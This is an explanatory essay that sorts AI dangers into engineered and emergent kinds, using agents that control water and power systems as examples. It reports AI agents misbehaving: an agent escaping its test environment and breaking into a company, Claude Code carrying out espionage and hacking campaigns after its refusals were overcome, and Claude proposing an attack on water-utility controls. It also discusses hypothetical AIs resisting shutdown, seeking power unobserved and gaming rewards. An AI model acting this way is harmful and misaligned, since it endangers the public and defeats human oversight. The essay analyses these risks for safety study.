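# Deliberately engineered danger and emergent danger from AI with access to critical systems

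## Where the aim came from and where the access came from

A powerful AI system can come to threaten human life through engineered danger or emergent danger. Engineered danger is a hazard that people create knowingly, by giving a capable system a harmful aim or access they know to be dangerous. Emergent danger comes from AI behaviour that nobody instructed or intended. The same system can present both. Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text, runs the pumps and treatment equipment of a town's water utility. A manager with a grudge could tell it to make the water unsafe. The agent could also poison the town without anyone intending harm. If it were told to cut treatment costs by ten per cent, it might treat the water less because that was the cheapest method it found and nothing in its training or instructions counted against it.

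People fall ill in both cases, but the remedies differ. A filter that rejects malicious orders would block the manager's orders but not the cost target, because an order to save money isn't malicious. Testing the agent in simulation might catch the under-treatment, but it would do little about a manager whose orders the agent is built to obey.

### The terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an AI agent that can alter a public water supply. Estimating the risk requires describing the hazard and estimating how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" associated with developing or deploying AI.

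*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model combined with an execution loop, which carries the work from one step to the next, and with tools such as browsers, messaging systems or the means to run code. In the water utility, the tools would include the sensors and the pump controls. The operator is whoever builds and deploys the agent.

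An aim is the outcome that an AI system's behaviour works towards, whether people set it or it arose in training or use. Having an aim in this sense does not require consciousness. Access means the tools, permissions and connections through which an AI system can affect the world. Critical systems, such as power grids, water supplies and nuclear command, are those whose failure or misuse can kill many people or disable a society.

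Misuse is harm done when a person directs an AI system towards a harmful end, as the manager does. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, defines misuse more narrowly, as use that goes against the developers' intentions. It classes systems built to do damage, such as autonomous weapons, separately as "harm by design". Misalignment is a divergence between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. The utility, for example, wanted cheaper water that was still safe, but its agent pursued only cheaper water.

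### Two questions in place of one

Misuse and misalignment both describe something wrong with the aim. But a system with a harmful aim, malicious or not, can't harm a town through its water supply unless it has access to the supply's controls. The distinction between engineered and emergent danger therefore splits into two questions, whether people set the harmful aim and whether people granted the access. Access is granted when people with the authority to give it gave it to the system, and taken when the system obtained it without authorization. If a thief gives an agent passwords stolen from the water utility, that access isn't granted, because the utility never agreed to it.

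| | People granted the access | The system took the access |
|---|---|---|
| **People set the harmful aim** | A manager orders the agent that runs the pumps to make the water unsafe. | An extortionist directs an agent to break into the utility's controls and contaminate the supply. |
| **People did not set the harmful aim** | The agent that runs the pumps under-treats the water to meet a cost target. | An agent employed to lower the utility's electricity bill, with no authority over the pumps, gets into their controls unasked and halts treatment whenever power is dear. |

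The arrangement is original to this reference. There are real cases of taken access outside water supply, and Chocron and colleagues cite two. In one, a suspected state-sponsored group ran Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets in an espionage campaign. In the other, an OpenAI agent that had escaped its test environment broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026.

Both cells in the upper row hold engineered danger, and the agent that breaks in to save on electricity is clearly an emergent danger. The pump agent that under-treats the water is harder to classify, because nobody wanted poisoned water but somebody connected the agent to the pumps. If the managers had no reason to expect trouble, the danger was emergent. If they had watched the agent ignore safety limits in trials and connected it anyway, they supplied access they knew to be dangerous, so the hazard was engineered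 even though the agent's aim was emergent.

Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm lying between obvious accidents and obvious attacks. Outsiders rarely know enough about developers' and deployers' internal decisions to judge such cases with certainty, so she classes an unclear case as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. This convention is sensible for a researcher working from press reports, but it means that some harm which people knowingly risked will be classed as unintentional.

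The classification also depends on whose intention counts. Chocron and colleagues sort harm by the operator's intention alone. They describe a browsing agent that reads an instruction planted on a web page and begins to leak data, and they class the harm as unintentional because the operator didn't want it. The same event belongs in the upper row of the table above, because whoever planted the instruction set the harmful aim. Sorting by the operator's intention suits their purpose of tracing a harmful agent back to an account, since they need to know whether the operator will try to avoid detection. Someone asking where the danger came from must also consider the outsider's intention.

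Where an agent's aim came from and where its access came from are not independent questions. The electricity agent breaks into the pump controls because they are useful for its aim, and the manager with a grudge picks the pump agent because it already has access to them. A utility can still act on the answers separately. It can withdraw a permission without knowing the agent's aims, or change a badly chosen target while leaving permissions unchanged.

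### Yampolskiy's matrix

Older classifications sort mainly by the origin of the aim. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the term "artificial intelligence hazard" for computer-related risks in which the threat comes primarily from the program's cognitive sophistication rather than "the specific properties of any actuators to which the system initially has access". An actuator is a device, such as a valve or a motor, that turns a signal into a physical effect. Because Bostrom specifies initial access, his term covers a sophisticated program that starts with only a text window but could gain control of dosing equipment through persuasion or hacking, but not a crude program that is dangerous because it already controls that equipment.

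In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took up Bostrom's term and asked how an AI becomes hazardous. He believed his was the first systematic attempt to classify the routes. His matrix crosses two stages, before and after deployment, with four causes. Three are external: deliberate human action, human mistakes, and the influence of the system's surroundings. The fourth is internal and covers changes the system makes to itself. The examples below are shortened from his.

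| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Someone builds malicious software, or an insider sabotages a safe project. | Designers give the system goals at odds with human safety. | People run a complete program from an unknown source, such as an extraterrestrial signal. | A system that improves itself acquires its own goals during development. |
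| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the sign of the goal, and a system meant to cure cancer maximizes the number of cases. | The system misunderstands a spoken command. | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly. | A superhuman system passes every test for years while waiting to take over. |

Some of these cells are more plausible today than others, and Yampolskiy rated the cosmic ray as highly unlikely. He also conceded that most of the problems fit several cells and that he had put each where it was most likely to occur. The pump agent shows why one problem can fit several cells. The manager's order clearly belongs under "on purpose", after deployment. The cost target belongs under "by mistake", but the stage depends on whether the developers built it in or the utility entered it later.

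The matrix has no separate column for access, which appears within the other columns. Under "on purpose", Yampolskiy lists hackers and campaigners for machine rights who help an unsafe AI escape from the laboratory where its builders had confined it for testing. They supply the access without setting a harmful aim, and some do so because they sincerely believe that every intelligent being should be free. Under "by mistake", he lists a system designed only to answer questions, which becomes dangerous when it tries to obtain more computing power regardless of the consequences. Here the system takes access for an aim that looked harmless. Yampolskiy was mainly interested in purposeful malevolent design, which he considered the most dangerous pathway.

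### The MIT repository's three variables

Slattery and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, later adapted Yampolskiy's matrix to sort the risks named in other people's classifications. They chose it because it was much cited, simple, and defined its categories well enough to use. They sorted a sample of risks, looked for those that did not fit, revised the categories and sorted again, through three rounds.

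The team split Yampolskiy's single list of causes into two variables, which no longer list "environment" separately. *Entity* records whether a decision or action by humans or by an AI system causes the risk. *Intent* records whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and therefore intentional, or an unexpected one. The team kept *Timing* from the original. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to begin when end users, and not just developers, are using the product. Each variable also has a level called "other" for risks that are ambiguous or fall between levels.

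The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) traces the database's growth from about 770 risks in 43 documents in August 2024 to its fourth version in December 2025. The latest published analysis, from March 2026, covers the 1,725 risks from 74 documents in that version, of which 1,480 had enough information for the team to sort them by cause. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent, and the other 30 per cent were unclear or mixed. AI systems caused 42 per cent of the risks and humans 38 per cent. About 62 per cent arose after deployment and 13 per cent before it.

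In this scheme, "intentional" covers an AI system acting on its own goals as well as a person acting on theirs, so the 35–35 split does not represent a tie between engineered and emergent danger. The team classed 52 per cent of risks in the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" as intentional and 14 per cent as unintentional. Chocron and colleagues would call nearly all such harm unintentional, since no operator sought it.

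When the published figures for combinations of variables are added up, risks that humans cause intentionally make up about 23 per cent of the total, and risks that AI systems cause intentionally about 8 per cent. (The figure for AI systems may be slightly low, because the team gives no number for combinations below 2 per cent, which include risks that AI systems cause intentionally before deployment.) About another 20 per cent are risks that AI systems cause unintentionally, including much biased or false output that has little to do with critical systems. The 23 per cent is the nearest thing in the repository to a count of engineered danger, though it includes fraud and propaganda as well as attacks and weapons. A deeper difficulty, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that many risks arise from human decisions and AI behaviour together. In the case of the under-treated water, people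 chose the target and the connection, and the agent found the shortcut.

### Why the counts are not probabilities

Each entry in the repository is a category or subcategory of risk named in a document. A danger that forty documents mention can appear forty times, and a document that divides fraud into five types contributes more entries than one that treats fraud as a single risk. The team recorded each risk as the document presented it, without inferring unstated intentions. The shares therefore describe what people who write risk classifications choose to list. If deliberate attacks on water supplies became ten times as likely, the 35 per cent would stay the same unless new documents changed the mix of entries. Slattery and colleagues say that the repository does not capture likelihood or severity. They add that a single reviewer sorted each risk, and that they have not yet tested whether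 outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

Counting actual events gives a different answer. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms and near misses, held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *incident overview*, which applies the repository's categories to those reports, about half of the incidents had an intentional cause. The initiative's *incident timeline* shows that this share grew every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans rather than AI systems.

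A language model classified the incidents behind these figures, and the initiative says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. The reports are voluntary. Hoffmann points out that the database depends on journalism and so overrepresents whatever catches attention or fits a current debate, which lately has meant people misusing generative AI. The kind of incident recorded is a more serious limitation. The largest group involves malicious actors, and the vast majority of that group consists of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Even a complete record of such cases would cover harms that are frequent and easy to cause. Its proportion of deepfake scams would be poor evidence about whether a water supply is more likely to fail because someone ordered an AI to disrupt it or because an AI was pursuing a cost target.

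## What it means to create the danger on purpose

Incident databases record whether a harm was intentional, but a person can intend one part of what happens and not another. When an AI system can affect something people depend on, four questions need separate answers. Did anyone want the harm itself, such as deaths in a blackout? Did anyone give the system a harmful aim? Did anyone choose to connect it to a critical system? And did they know the risk of connecting it? An engineer who connects a well-tested agent to a power grid intends the connection but no harm. Someone who tells a chatbot to end the world, just to see what it will do, has given it a harmful aim without wanting the world to end.

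### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers have long separated states of mind in this way. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US state criminal laws, divides them into four grades.

| Grade | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The person's conscious object is to cause the harm. | A saboteur directs an agent to black out a city in midwinter because he wants people to die. |
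| **Knowledge** | The person may not want the harm but is practically certain that it will follow. | An extortionist has an agent cut off a district until the city pays, aware that patients on home ventilators will almost certainly die. |
| **Recklessness** | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. | A company connects an agent to the grid after watching it fail in trials. |
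| **Negligence** | The person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it. | A company connects the agent without reading the supplier's warning. |

The code applies the grades to each element of an offence separately, so someone can purposely make a connection and be reckless about the resulting deaths.

Danger is engineered if someone creates it purposely, knowingly or recklessly. A lawyer would usually call people reckless if they give a system access that they know to be dangerous, because they know of a risk but needn't be certain of any harm. Danger created through negligence is emergent, although the negligent person may still deserve blame.

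Suppose a grid operator gives an AI agent full control of its network to make electricity cheaper, knowing that the agent is unreliable. The danger is engineered because the operator connected the agent on purpose and knew the risk, even though the company's aim is harmless and nobody there wants a blackout.

How reckless the company is depends partly on the period considered. Suppose the agent mishandled 3 of 200 simulated storms (1.5 per cent) badly enough to black out a city, and the region has 40 storms a year. If each storm carries the same independent chance of failure, the probability of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.985^40, or about 45 per cent, in the first year and 1 − 0.985^200, or about 95 per cent, over five years. A manager who is reckless about a blackout in the coming year is therefore close to practically certain of one within five years.

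The failure rate should be compared with that of human controllers, who also black out cities. If the company's own staff had mishandled six of the same 200 storms, handing over control would have made the grid safer, and the risk would be much easier to justify.

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) would probably have classed the grid operator differently. Their paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI, *Unethical Research*, lists putting a system in charge of critical infrastructure among the mistakes of "ill-informed but not purposefully malevolent" designers. That description fits a company that has never tested its agent, but not one that has seen the test results. Their division into intentional and unintentional routes has no obvious place for a person who knows the risk but doesn't want the harm.

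Making awareness the test creates a bad incentive, because a company could have its danger classed as emergent by never running trials. Courts deal with the same problem through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which they treat a person who suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it as if that person had known. A company that cancels its trials because it expects bad results should also be treated as having known about the danger.

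### Three cases in which people set the aim

In April 2023, someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity and posted a video of the result. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified copy of Auto-GPT, open-source software that lets a language model break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and exchange messages with other agents, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The user gave it those tools, assigned it the role of a power-hungry and manipulative AI, and set its goals, which also included world domination and immortality.

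ChaosGPT looked up the most destructive weapons, settled on a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961, and tried to attract followers on Twitter. It also tried to recruit a second agent, which replied that it worked only for peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive that agent, failed, and went back to searching the web. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that the total effect was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

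The user clearly set the harmful aim, but publishing the run as a video suggests curiosity or a joke more than a wish for human extinction. There was little danger because the model was weak and its tools, a search engine and a Twitter account, were limited. Giving the same instructions to a much stronger agent with access to industrial controls could be dangerous even if the user was joking.

The people behind the espionage campaign known as GTG-1002 deliberately used AI to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government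 agencies. They also built the system that put Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work on those targets, and deceived the model about the work's purpose. Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from surveying the targets' systems to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion, and the attackers succeeded against a small number of targets.

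Those percentages come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that independent researchers disputed the disclosure because Anthropic released no technical traces that outsiders could check. The exact share matters little to the question of where the danger came from, though, because the attackers would have supplied the entire harmful aim whether they did a tenth of the work or nine tenths.

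The third case is less clear-cut. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Gambit Security, the security company that investigated, blamed a small group. Check Point Research describes a single operator. The human contribution included more than 1,000 written requests, which led to more than 5,000 commands. Gambit attributed about 75 per cent of the remote activity to Claude. GPT-4.1 turned data from 305 servers into 2,597 reports. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* (Lee, 2026) reports that some 400 million records were compromised and that the attacker set tasks and left the AI systems to work out the steps.

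Claude did not comply straight away. It warned the user about malicious intent, according to the news report that Schneier quotes in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. It refused some requests throughout the campaign, but the attacker needed only about 40 minutes to overcome its main restrictions.

During the same campaign, the attacker got into the office network of a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area and told Claude to gather intelligence there. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the attacker had no earlier objective involving control systems and showed no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude singled out a server that connected the office network to the utility's industrial systems, rated it a significant target, and tried to get in. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached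 the controls.

The attacker meant to steal data. According to Dragos, however, the idea of going after the water controls came from Claude, while it was carrying out a task the attacker had set without specifying that step. The attacker may have approved the step once it came up, which would make the attempt on the controls deliberate too. If not, the attacker was reckless about the water supply, because they had let a capable agent loose inside a utility with orders to see what was there. The danger was engineered in either case, but the utility could not have worked out which systems to protect just from knowing what the attacker wanted at the outset.

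### Why anyone would build one

All three cases relied on general-purpose models that companies had built for ordinary work. A person could go further and build a system meant to kill on a large scale. In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that machines with human-level learning are possible because brains are biological machines. Such machines would probably overtake people, since computers can copy themselves and share what each copy learns. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. He concludes that once the principles of superintelligence are known, somebody could build a system whose goals endanger humanity.

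Bengio argues that some people who could create a dangerous AI would do so, and he points to the usual sources of violence: anger at injustice, hateful ideologies and cults, sociopathy and psychotic episodes. Such people do limited damage at present because they are fairly rare and seldom have the means to harm humanity as a whole. A public recipe, together with cheap enough hardware, would give them the means. Their rarity would then be weak protection. If, for illustration, one in ten million of the world's eight billion people wanted to destroy humanity, there would be about 800 of them, and only one would have to succeed for Bengio's argument to hold. He contrasts such an AI with nuclear weapons, which take enormous capital and expertise to make, and which destroy one city or region at a time.

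In Bengio's essay, the people who deliberately build dangerous AI want the harm itself. Pistono and Yampolskiy list a wider range of builders, most of whom want something else. Militaries and governments want dominance, corporations want a monopoly, and criminals want a machine to take the risk and the responsibility for them. Doomsday cults do want the end of the world. The list also includes unethical safety researchers who build a problematic AI to justify their funding. Pistono and Yampolskiy point out that wanting to control a group of people, or to gain an advantage over someone, is enough to make a malevolent system attractive.

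Pistono and Yampolskiy's list of people who deliberately build dangerous AI includes those who deny that AI is dangerous and ignore caution to prove it. These people don't belong on the list, because they intend neither the harm nor a harmful aim. If they have persuaded themselves that there is no risk, they are negligent, and the danger they create is emergent. Their inclusion shows how easily a deliberate project can be mistaken for deliberate harm.

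### The claim that purposeful design is the worst case

Yampolskiy, whose matrix of pathways has a column for deliberate action, argued that an AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other type of unsafe component. He also saw this as an answer to sceptics who say that the dangers of future AI are side effects of particular designs and may never appear, since that objection does not apply when somebody builds in the danger deliberately. In a later article for general readers, *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine*, he was a little more cautious and wrote that purposeful design would "probably" have the direst consequences.

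The argument compares worst cases. If a malicious designer could choose any dangerous design that could come about by accident, then the worst design available to that designer is at least as harmful as the worst accidental one. This is sound, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build the worst design, and an unlikely worst case can matter less than a milder accident that happens often.

The premise that *M* contains *A* is also doubtful. People can't deliberately install a flaw that nobody yet understands. A malicious designer would also want to keep out many known flaws, because they would spoil the attack. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic regards such errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

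A small group is also limited to the designs it can afford. If only a handful of companies can pay for the most capable systems, an accident in one of those systems may do more harm than anything the group could build. But Chocron and colleagues observe that even malicious operators use models hosted by the companies that sell them, because this spares them the expense of running their own and gives them the best capabilities available. Every call to the model then passes through the company and leaves a record tied to an account. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. Lee reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described banning another group, which had used swarms of agents to attack about 50 organizations, including operators of critical infrastructure.

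Monitoring of this kind doesn't necessarily stop an attack in time. The GTG-1002 group had already got into some of its targets, and the Mexican campaign lasted about two and a half months. Check Point Research also notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' mistakes or monitoring by the model's provider, and none through the victims' defences. Attackers who avoid such mistakes and run their own models would therefore be missing from the evidence. Bengio expected hardware to become cheaper and open-source models to improve, which would make both cost and the need for secrecy less of a constraint.

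Even a person with a capable private model would face obstacles. Lee cites a 2025 report by RAND, a US research organization, which found that turning AI-generated knowledge into a working biological weapon would still require specialist expertise and physical laboratory work.

Governments can avoid most of these limits. They have the money, and Pistono and Yampolskiy warn that national security and trade secrecy could both keep a malevolent project from being inspected. But a government has a population and territory to lose, so it is much less likely than a cult to want everyone dead. Yampolskiy's worst case requires an organization that has a state's resources and wants to kill everyone, and few if any organizations today meet both conditions.

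A government that creates a danger on purpose might cause more harm than it intended. Bengio imagines a military AI that is ordered to destroy an enemy's computer infrastructure and comes to treat the enemy population as an obstacle. An attack on the population would then be an emergent danger that arose from a deliberately engineered one.

The claim about defence is stronger. A human adversary can adapt, as the Mexican attacker did when Claude refused, and someone guarding a power grid against deliberate attack has to plan for that. An ordinary software bug doesn't adapt. But an AI system that competently pursued an emergent aim might also look for ways round a defence, even if nobody had made it malevolent.

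### Competition and careful people

In a 2019 Lawfare essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural causes, meaning the incentives and competition that shape how people build and use the technology. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses a system or a system behaves in unintended ways. Intervening earlier, on the pressure that led to that step, may work better. An example is the pressure on a grid operator to cut costs.

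Dangerous autonomy can spread without anyone wanting it, as an example in Bengio's essay shows. Companies competing for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that giving AI systems more autonomy makes the systems stronger. Bengio compares the process to evolution, because developers try many small variations, the more powerful systems win, and others copy them. His remedies include national rules and an international treaty against giving powerful systems autonomy, since a single company that held back would lose ground.

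Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, tries to fit such cases into the older scheme by defining misuse broadly, as catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions. The definition includes a category he calls "decay", in which society becomes fragile without a war or takeover. In one of his scenarios, intense competition rushes profitable but unreliable AI into medicine, social work and diplomacy. He rates decay as highly plausible but less severe than war, and acknowledges that he is relying on intuition. This broad definition covers structural causes, but it also puts an overworked hospital manager who adopts unreliable AI in the same category as a terrorist.

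The distinction between engineered and emergent danger can accommodate part of the objection without that stretch. Competition may explain why the grid operator connected an agent to the grid, but the danger is still engineered because the operator knew the agent was unreliable. Similarly, a lorry driver who speeds because his employer sets impossible schedules is still speeding.

In the harder case, nobody takes an unreasonable risk. Suppose fifty grid operators could all wait for a safer agent, but each would lose business by waiting alone. Each connects an agent now and accepts a 1 per cent chance of a major blackout in the coming year, a risk its managers can defend as small compared with the savings. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one blackout somewhere is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40 per cent. If all fifty rely on the same agent, a shared fault could bring down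 many grids at once.

When a blackout comes, it will count as emergent, since nobody wanted it and no single operator was reckless. That description of the hazard is correct, but it doesn't explain why fifty companies took the same risk in the same year. To explain that, we also have to ask what would have happened to a company that waited. A regulator who asked this might set one reliability standard for all fifty operators, so that none of them lost business by waiting.

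## Whether dangerous aims can arise without being built in

"Emergent" behaviour can mean behaviour that nobody instructed, that nobody intended, or that nobody foresaw. A blackout that no grid operator wanted is emergent in the second sense. The examples below show how behaviour can be emergent in one of these senses but not in another.

| What happens | Instructed? | Intended? | Foreseen? |
|---|---|---|---|
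| As a joke, someone tells an agent to shut down a city's water supply, and to their horror it succeeds. | Yes | No | No |
| A saboteur sets a grid agent an impossible savings target, expecting it to skimp on maintenance until the power fails. | No | Yes | Yes |
| An oil company sells fuel that it knows will warm the climate. | No | No | Yes |
| A social network sets its software to maximize clicks, and users' feeds fill with clickbait. | No | No | No |

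The oil example comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He used it in a 2019 Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Facebook. The exchange is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell argued that nobody created fossil-fuel corporations to endanger humanity, yet they anticipated global warming and began planning for it five decades earlier.

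LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years before the debate, and that companies correct such targets when bad side effects appear. If a company kept such a target after seeing those effects, it could no longer call them unforeseen.

The power failure is an engineered danger because the saboteur intends it, even though the agent's instructions mention only money. Similarly, saying that the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face only followed its instructions wouldn't show whether anyone intended the break-in. Foreseeing that an agent could fail doesn't make the danger engineered if thorough tests indicate that failure is very unlikely.

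### The case that somebody must build the danger in

In October 2014 the philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the New York Review of Books. He could easily imagine a conscious mind programming robots to kill every human in sight, but he thought it unrealistic that superintelligent computers would set out to destroy humanity by themselves. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a critical reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes his reason that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". People design machines to behave as if they had a psychology, but in Searle's view there is no psychological reality behind it.

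LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the 2019 Scientific American article that started the Facebook debate. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Intelligence doesn't produce that drive, any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they are largely solitary and the females don't seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

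Together the two versions give this argument:

1. A machine will set out to kill or dominate people only if it has a motive for doing so.
2. Intelligence alone does not supply such a motive.
3. Machines lack what makes such motives possible in animals, which is consciousness according to Searle and an evolved drive according to LeCun and Zador.
4. A machine will therefore have such a motive only if people build one in.
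5. Competent designers will not build one in by accident.
6. So if a machine sets out to kill or dominate people, somebody designed it to.

Searle's own example weakens the premise about consciousness. The robots he imagined would have no more beliefs or desires than any other computer, yet they would kill everyone they recognized as human. A machine can therefore be deadly without a motive in his sense. He would need to show that deadly behaviour can come only from a conscious programmer, which doesn't follow from the machine's lack of consciousness.

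In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine summarizes Searle as concluding that computers pose no danger unless people misuse them, as people can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. But fire has no will, and many house fires start by accident.

Searle also left room for conscious machines. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes his distinction between a computer model of a heart, which pumps nothing, and an artificial heart, which duplicates what a real heart does. He allowed that people might someday duplicate the brain in the same way, including its consciousness. His reassurance therefore covers only machines that simulate thought.

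Russell, whom MIRI quotes, worries about machines that become very good at choosing actions that score well on an objective when the objective leaves out something people care about. He says this worry never depended on machines being conscious.

LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't rely on claims about consciousness. They are probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But they infer that a machine without that desire will have only the aims people chose for it, and this inference is the weak point in their argument.

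### Aims that training produces

Developers of modern AI systems rarely program an aim in directly. They run the system on many examples, score its behaviour, and adjust its internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim a system learns can differ in two ways from what its developers wanted. Thorstad (2026) gives examples of both in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

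One cause of unintended behavior is reward misspecification, in which the score measures the wrong thing. Researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering.

Unintended aims can also arise through goal misgeneralization, in which the scoring is correct but the system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied a high score in training. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to collect keys for their own sake. When researchers put it in an environment full of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and then deforested environments where they were scarce.

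Nobody built in the aim of hoarding keys. These experiments refute the claim that a machine can have only the aims people choose for it. They don't show that a machine could acquire an aim that endangers humanity, and Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of such predictions, points out that no known case of misgeneralization comes close to that. Many of the examples also involve very simple systems, whereas a language model trained on text covering most of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys misses the point of the game.

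### Fetching the coffee

Even an aim that people chose carefully can lead to other aims. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Tarsney (2025) recounts in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal. The usual candidates are staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources and information. For example, an agent that makes paperclips will probably make fewer if someone dismantles it or gives it a different goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

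Russell gives the example of a machine that receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and nothing otherwise. With probability *p*, a person will switch it off on the way. The machine's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone, and 1 if it presses a button that disables the person. Pressing the button is better whenever *p* is above 0, even though nobody gave the machine hatred, ambition or an instinct for survival.

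LeCun replied that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a bare objective. Designers would add safeguard terms and keep the ability to add more if the machine behaved badly. In the coffee example, they could subtract a penalty *c* whenever the machine presses the button. The expected reward from pressing is then 1 − *c*, which is less than 1 − *p* if *c* is greater than *p*. If the chance of a shutdown is 1 per cent, a penalty of 0.05 is ample.

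The safeguard works only on the action the designers thought of. If the machine can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach its switch, and locking the door carries no penalty, its expected reward goes back up to 1. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, objected that there are too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one.

Zador questioned whether disabling people would be the best plan outside Russell's toy example, since people would retaliate. He compared that plan to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but unnatural. He added that a sufficiently powerful machine could protect itself in countless other ways, such as by putting a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

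In the earlier reply that MIRI quotes, Russell explained why optimization can favour unnatural solutions. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, the optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If a larger X brought even a slight advantage and nothing penalized a very negative Y, 642 and −638 would beat 2 and 2, although a person would find that solution bizarre.

LeCun also observed that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of an errand that ends, but a grid agent's task never finishes. He also noted that intelligent machines would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that people could build a second machine specialized in neutralizing the first. Those measures might contain a machine with a dangerous aim, but they don't bear on whether such an aim can arise by accident.

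His suggestion that designers could simply change a faulty objective depends on the machine letting them. According to the instrumental argument, the machine will resist, because it will do less to achieve its current goal if it is given a new one. Philosophers disagree about this step. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards keeping those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

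*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a difficulty in training a machine to accept correction. If developers penalized every grab for power that they noticed, the training could end up rewarding the system for seeking power discreetly, or when nobody is watching closely, because power often helps a system do well on its task.

LeCun compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes will kill people. He agreed that this is true but asked why anyone would leave out the brakes. However, a car with faulty brakes kills people even though nobody designed it to, and if its makers overlooked the fault, the danger is emergent. LeCun later wrote that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". His brakes argument supports only the weaker claim that competent designers would prevent such threats.

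He also said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because systems learned an objective in advance and then carried out their task without regard to that objective. That claim is now out of date, as Claude Code's part in the GTG-1002 campaign shows.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

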